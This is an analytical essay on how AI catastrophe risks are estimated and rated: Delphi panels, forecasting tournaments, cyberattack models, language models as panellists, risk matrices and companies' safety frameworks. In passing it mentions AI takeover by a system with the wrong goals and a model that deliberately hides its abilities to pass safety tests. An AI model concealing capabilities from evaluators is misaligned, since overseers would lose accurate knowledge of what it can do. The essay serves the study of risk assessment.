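Saeri and colleagues do not report how much experts changed their answers between rounds, in the paper or in the supplements on its design and results. This is a serious gap, because revision after feedback distinguishes a Delphi study from a survey. The survey form also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an estimate unchanged. The study's data are public, so other researchers may be able to calculate the changes.

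### What the averages hide

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than most. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' referrals, 20% completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk probably think the risk is important. The experts rated only their own specialities, which may have pushed the estimates up further. The researchers chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they accept that specialists may be worse calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities are further from how often the events occur.

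The experts also disagreed most about the worst outcomes, so the choice of average matters. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The mean is 13.6%, but the median is 5%. A risk can therefore be among the 18 risks above 10% even if most experts rated it lower. The mean makes sense for a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, but it can be a poor guide to what a typical expert believes.

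The confidence intervals show roughly how much each mean might change with another group of similar experts. For dangerous capabilities, the interval is 16.9% to 26.4%. The intervals do not account for the possibility that such experts all worry too much or too little.

Readers also cannot combine the 18 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a single disaster could count several times. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

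### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) made estimates, exchanged reasons and updated. The experts still ended up far more worried about AI than the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues suggest that "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not. Rosenberg and colleagues have tried this with people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate, and most of the disagreement remained.

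Saeri and colleagues put the tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Even the higher figure is about a sixtieth of the 21.5% their Delphi panel gave for dangerous capabilities. But a catastrophe in the tournament had to kill about 800 million people, while the Delphi study required only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The tournament forecasters also answered years earlier, when AI was much less capable. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from specialists being more pessimistic. Finding out would require asking both groups the same question, with the same threshold, at the same time.

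Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since it treats 2% and 20% as consistent, and a company might accept a 2% risk but refuse a 20% one. The platform question they cite also uses a different threshold (1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses).

The tournaments resemble Delphi studies because people revise their forecasts after hearing reasons, but participants argue with each other directly instead of reading an anonymous summary. Platforms such as Metaculus let people update whenever they like, without organised rounds. One-off surveys, such as the large poll of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, give respondents no feedback. Saeri and colleagues' study has the defining features of the Delphi method, though there are no figures for how much the feedback mattered.

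### One ransomware scenario, in numbers

Experts can estimate the steps that lead to harm instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelling nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage, the expected damage is $25 million a year.

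The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then asked how AI would change it. To specify how capable the AI was, they tied the estimates to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts assumed that a particular hacking task was the hardest one an AI model could solve, then estimated what attackers could do with that model. When a new model comes out, its benchmark score indicates which estimates apply.

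Murray and colleagues ran what they call a "modified Delphi" study with nine cybersecurity experts, covering only a ransomware scenario. The experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion of their main disagreements in between. Because they talked to one another, they lost at least some of the anonymity of a Delphi panel. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to make the estimates, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

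The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, which cannot go above 100%. They also differed more as the benchmark task became harder. The estimates are multiplied together, so if one expert's figures for the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack are each three times another's, the total will be 27 times as high, even if the two agree on the chance of success.

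In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems at the time of the study raised the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but argue that publishing them is still useful because experts can see which factor they disagree about. This is an advantage over Saeri and colleagues' percentages, where two experts who both say 20% may be imagining different disasters.

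Another nine experts might have given quite different answers. In an earlier study that Murray also led, two panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculate that the panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across five levels of AI capability. This supports Sackman's complaint about reliability, since both panels answered the same questions.

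Lorenz and Fritz also report how much the spread of expert estimates changed between rounds, a figure that is missing for Saeri and colleagues' study. In the ransomware study, their measure of spread fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. The discussion therefore had a noticeable effect, though a narrower spread does not show that the estimates became more accurate.

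### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They gave a model five roles, including malware analyst, threat intelligence analyst and compliance officer. A model also replaced the organisers, writing the summaries between rounds.

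No one can check an estimate of the damage from future AI-assisted attacks, so the researchers first tested the approach on scores they already knew. They took published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and had a panel estimate it from the rest. Estimates from the two strongest commercial models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

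These results provide little evidence about the Delphi method itself, because each panel answered only once, with no feedback or revision. The task was also relatively easy, because the models could compare a named AI agent with others whose scores they could see. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond its examples. Estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe requires the same kind of extrapolation.

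The models were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each panellist gave a plausible range along with its estimate, but the range contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals. A company that assumed such a range covered nearly every realistic outcome would often find the true value outside it. Newer models may do better, but a new test would be needed to show that.

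When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with language models, the panels mostly matched the human experts on probabilities but disagreed with them more on quantities such as the number of attackers. They also gave much lower figures for the ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, averaging $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five panellists in each language-model panel started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), the average over all successful attacks. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

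This is good evidence for keeping a written record of reasons, whoever is on the panel. From the numbers alone, the models and the experts would have seemed to disagree about ransomware, when they were answering different questions. Language-model studies are also easy to repeat. In a test on sea-level rise, Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after the original expert study and reran the panel, which lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

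Agreement within such a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. In the ransomware test, feedback cut the average difference between the five roles on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the difference between the same role on two different models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the gap between models, rather than by how closely the panel agrees at the end.

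## Rating very unlikely, catastrophic AI outcomes

A company that has a panel's estimate still has to choose a cell for it in the risk matrix. This is fairly easy for bicycle thefts and kitchen fires, because the possible losses are limited and the likelihoods are well above zero. It is harder for the worst AI outcomes, because their severity has no obvious upper limit and their likelihood may be so close to zero that a tiny error makes the estimated risk a thousand times larger or smaller.

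### Severity without a ceiling

The top severity band usually has a minimum but no maximum. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who apply conventional safety engineering to AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Taken literally, this would stop the matrix from ranking existential risks, because infinity times one in a billion is the same as infinity times one in ten. All existential risks would share the highest score, and a safeguard that made one of them less likely would not lower its score.

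Feakins and colleagues address this problem with a principle from British safety regulation, which requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This usefully shifts attention to the measures a company could take. But judging whether a cost is disproportionate requires some idea of how much harm the safeguard would prevent. No cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so the principle also requires severity to be finite.

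Counting only people alive today puts the death toll of human extinction at about 8 billion, though it ignores everyone who would have been born later. If each band covers ten times as many deaths as the last, a scale that starts at 1 million deaths needs only four bands to reach 8 billion. Koessler and Schuett suggest a smaller change. They take an existing AI risk matrix in which a single death can count as "catastrophic" and add a "global" band above it. This separates worldwide disasters from individual deaths, but a bad pandemic and human extinction could still fall in the same band.

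Saeri and colleagues put different kinds of harm on one scale for their Delphi study, which is harder than counting deaths. Their catastrophic band starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In cost-benefit analyses, US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, 1 million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold.

The mismatch can put harms in the wrong order. The next band down, "severe", includes anything up to 1 million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. An epidemic that killed 500,000 people would be rated severe, below a catastrophic financial loss of $100 billion, even though the epidemic is 50 times as bad if each life is valued at $10 million. A $50 billion loss fits in no band. After a pilot, the researchers had raised the catastrophic floor from $10 billion because some risks already cause more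 damage than that each year, but they didn't raise the top of the severe band.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that lasting authoritarian rule, which their scale equates with 1 million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million, and that agreeing on a better scale would require a separate Delphi study.

### Likelihoods close to zero

The UK government's National Risk Register lists threats to the country and includes a risk matrix. In their experiments, Sutherland and colleagues used its five likelihood bands, the lowest of which was "less than 0.2%". With 8 billion lives at stake, that band runs from zero to 16 million expected deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction (8 expected deaths) falls in the same cell as a one-in-a-thousand chance (8 million). Because the band goes down to zero, Cox's theorem implies that a consistent matrix must color the whole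 row green, so executives who follow such a matrix would give both risks the lowest priority. A designer could add rows for one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and so on, but this helps only if someone can tell which row a risk belongs in.

Choosing different experts can also move a risk by several rows. The table sorts estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe by 2030 into the register's bands.

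| Likelihood band | Estimates |
|---|---|
| **Above 25%** | None |
| **5% to 25%** | Delphi panel: averages for all 24 risks, with or without mitigations |
| **1% to 5%** | None |
| **0.2% to 1%** | Highest tournament estimate (0.35%) |
| **Below 0.2%** | Lowest tournament estimate (0.01%) |

The panel's likelihood estimates are two or three rows above those from the forecasting tournaments. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. But a matrix with an open-ended top severity band puts both definitions in the same column, so the whole gap would look like a disagreement about likelihood.

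The table also shows range compression within the Delphi study. All 24 risks fall in the same row, with or without mitigations. The panel thought mitigations would cut the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%, but a manager looking at the matrix would see no improvement.

Splitting a risk into finer parts lowers the ratings, as it did with the household's bicycle. If a company lists 20 routes by which terrorists could use its model to cause a pandemic, each with a chance of 0.1%, every route is rated green, but a single entry for the total of about 2% would fall in the middle row. This can happen even when the company isn't trying to hide anything, because a careful team that thinks of more routes will end up with a greener chart than a careless one.

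Koessler and Schuett ask companies to describe all risks at a similar level of detail. This makes comparisons between risks fairer, but if a company splits every risk into equally narrow scenarios, the ratings all fall. A better remedy is to estimate the likelihood of each route to the same outcome as a number, rather than a colour, and add up these numbers before choosing a row of the matrix.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

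Green might still seem right for a catastrophe whose calculated probability is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure can be misleading. A calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability must include the chance that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

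Suppose a report's estimate of the probability of a disaster is one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, so the overall probability is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

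The chance that a risk estimate rests on a mistake may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can be in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

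The main example comes from particle physics. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the chance that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. The flaw turned out to be harmless, as the corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

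*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that the reasoning behind this figure is mistaken is bound to be much larger.

For most estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But there is very little room below one in a billion, so almost any correction to an estimate that small will be upwards. One objection is that the argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

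The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use, so the formula is better for testing someone else's confidence than for producing an estimate. For example, if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Anyone who calls the collider safe on the basis of that argument alone needs a reason to believe the chance is that low.

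The formula hardly affects large estimates of AI risk, like the Delphi panel's 21.5%, because adding one in a million to them makes no difference. It matters when a company concludes from its tests that a model is almost certainly safe. Suppose the tests imply a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that they missed a dangerous capability and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they did. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, 100 times higher than the tests imply.

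A second, independent argument can bring the estimate back down, and the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments. If another set of tests would catch 99% of what the first set missed, the overall chance falls to about two in a million. But a model that deliberately hides its abilities might pass both sets, and then the second would add much less. All of these figures fall in the bottom row of the risk register, so its bands would not show the differences between them.

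### Koessler and Schuett's adaptations

Koessler and Schuett thought catastrophes themselves might be too hard to rate, so they proposed several ways to adapt the matrix. One is to rate the sources of a catastrophe instead. For a terrorist attack with a new pathogen, a company would rate the risk that users get past each of the model's safeguards. For a takeover by an AI system with the wrong goals, it would rate the risk that particular dangerous capabilities and tendencies emerge.

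Rating the sources of a catastrophe has an advantage over rating the catastrophe itself, because a company can test how often people get past a safeguard but not how often civilisation collapses. However, it is hard to work out the risk of the catastrophe from the ratings of its sources. Suppose a model has three safeguards, each with a 20% chance of failing independently. If an attacker has to beat all three, the chance of success is 0.8%. If beating any one is enough, it is 49%. The matrix would show the same three entries in both cases. Severity is just as hard to rate, since a failed safeguard may lead to nothing or to a pandemic. Breaking a catastrophe into sources also brings back the problem of splitting.

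Another proposal is to give severity more weight than likelihood. In Koessler and Schuett's example, a risk with "global" severity and a middling likelihood gets top priority, while a risk with the highest likelihood but only "major" severity gets the second-highest. This helps with risks in the middle rows but doesn't settle how to rate those in the bottom row, where likelihood is lowest. If global risks are red even there, a one-in-a-trillion risk outranks a likely disaster that would kill thousands. If they are green, the matrix still gives very unlikely catastrophes low priority.

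Users may also give severity extra weight themselves. Sutherland and colleagues asked people whether a local government should pay to make a flood one step less likely or one step less severe, at the same cost. People tended to choose the reduction in severity, and changing the design of the matrix made no difference. If the matrix's colours already favour severity, these users would be giving it extra weight a second time.

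The most radical proposal is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how exposed a system is to harm. A company would rate vulnerability as high, medium or low, mainly by checking whether it has effective controls to prevent an event and to limit the damage afterwards. It could also consider how fast the harm would arrive and whether somebody would have to cause it on purpose. Koessler and Schuett describe this as an emerging approach to rare and highly uncertain risks.

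Vulnerability ratings would have better evidence behind them, because a company knows much more about its own controls than about the probability of a catastrophe. They would also show which controls need work. But vulnerability is only part of risk. A company that rates only vulnerability would treat a weakness that thousands of people are trying to exploit the same as one that nobody has reason to exploit. The adapted matrix is therefore suitable for deciding which safeguards to strengthen, but not for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to release a model.

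### How AI developers rate their risks

One developer multiplies its ratings into a score from 1 to 64. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework for managing severe AI risks, including the chip maker NVIDIA. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out NVIDIA's method, which applies from August 2025:

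risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores range from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other four factors scores 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that is permanent, instantaneous, hidden or random. The lowest possible overall score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Severity in this formula depends on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins, but not on how many people are harmed. A hazard with a very low probability can therefore score at most 16, even if it would kill everyone. A hidden, medium-probability bug that instantly and permanently deletes people's holiday photos at random scores 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. The frequency scale adds to the problem because it counts a "high" probability as only four times a "very low" one, when the real difference could be a factor of a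 million.

The worked example gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49, which no combination of the listed ratings can produce. The nearest possible score is 48.

Simkin and colleagues say that a risk's exact score offers little insight and that comparing risks across models is far more valuable, but this formula fails at that comparison. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when it published the method, though. If it did develop one, it would test the model against extreme scenarios in addition to scoring its risks, and an independent committee would have to approve the detailed risk assessment.

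Other frameworks tend to define risk levels in words. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. The grades cover published commitments, so a company's internal practice may be better or worse.

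### Whether to use probabilities at all

Some critics want companies to publish numerical risk estimates. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none made provisions for "putting probabilities on anything". They want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including the chance that it fails to foresee a dangerous capability, fails to detect one, or cannot contain it. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the paper represents only its authors' views.

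Their best example is AI that is extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic acknowledged this risk in its framework but left it out of its commitments because it was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues respond that leaving it out would require a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage, not just a lack of understanding. This is a strong point, because leaving a risk out has the same effect on decisions as rating it close to zero. Some of the frameworks they reviewed were early versions, including OpenAI's from 2023, which the company has since replaced. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

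Nuclear power has numerical risk limits. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* reports that US regulators require operators to show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. The Delphi panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe over five years above 10% for many risks. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the core-damage limit.

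Nuclear engineers, however, can learn from experience when their estimates are badly wrong. If 400 reactors each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, the world would see an accident about every 25 years. For other catastrophic risks, Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether the model used to estimate the catastrophe also correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. AI companies could do this with cyberattacks or failed safeguards, although accurate predictions of small incidents may be little evidence that a model is right about an AI takeover.

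Many companies prefer capability thresholds to estimating the chance of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. A company decides in advance that it will add certain safeguards or withhold the model if the model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Testing a model's capabilities is easier than forecasting how people will use them, and the threshold gives engineers a definite rule to act on.

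Such a rule still requires a judgment about probability, because somebody has to decide that the risk is acceptable below the threshold, or above it with the safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders struggle to check that judgment when a company does not state how much risk it accepts. Collman and colleagues add that tests show only the minimum a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that its members are still working out which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable, and says that this needs public discussion.

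Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires and the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but for human extinction from AI they have neither a record of similar events nor a theory to calculate from. They have to rely on personal judgment, and a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster is good at judging tiny probabilities.

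Forecasts of very unlikely catastrophes are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. If every forecast were exactly right, this would still happen 37% of the time. It would also be the most likely result if the true chances were 100 times smaller. The record therefore cannot show whether the forecaster is well calibrated or greatly overestimates the risks.

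*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to rely on, and NASA still had to decide. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested estimates. The essay also responds to the worry that a big enough imagined disaster, however unlikely, could justify banning almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works only for someone who already gives those claims some weight, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that anyone should.

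Some decisions don't require agreement on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of an accident that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the accident would be a $10 trillion loss, so the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 0.02%. People who put that chance at 1% and at 20% can agree to buy it. If the only way to halve the risk is a delay that costs $1 trillion, the break-even point rises to 20%, and the decision depends on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.
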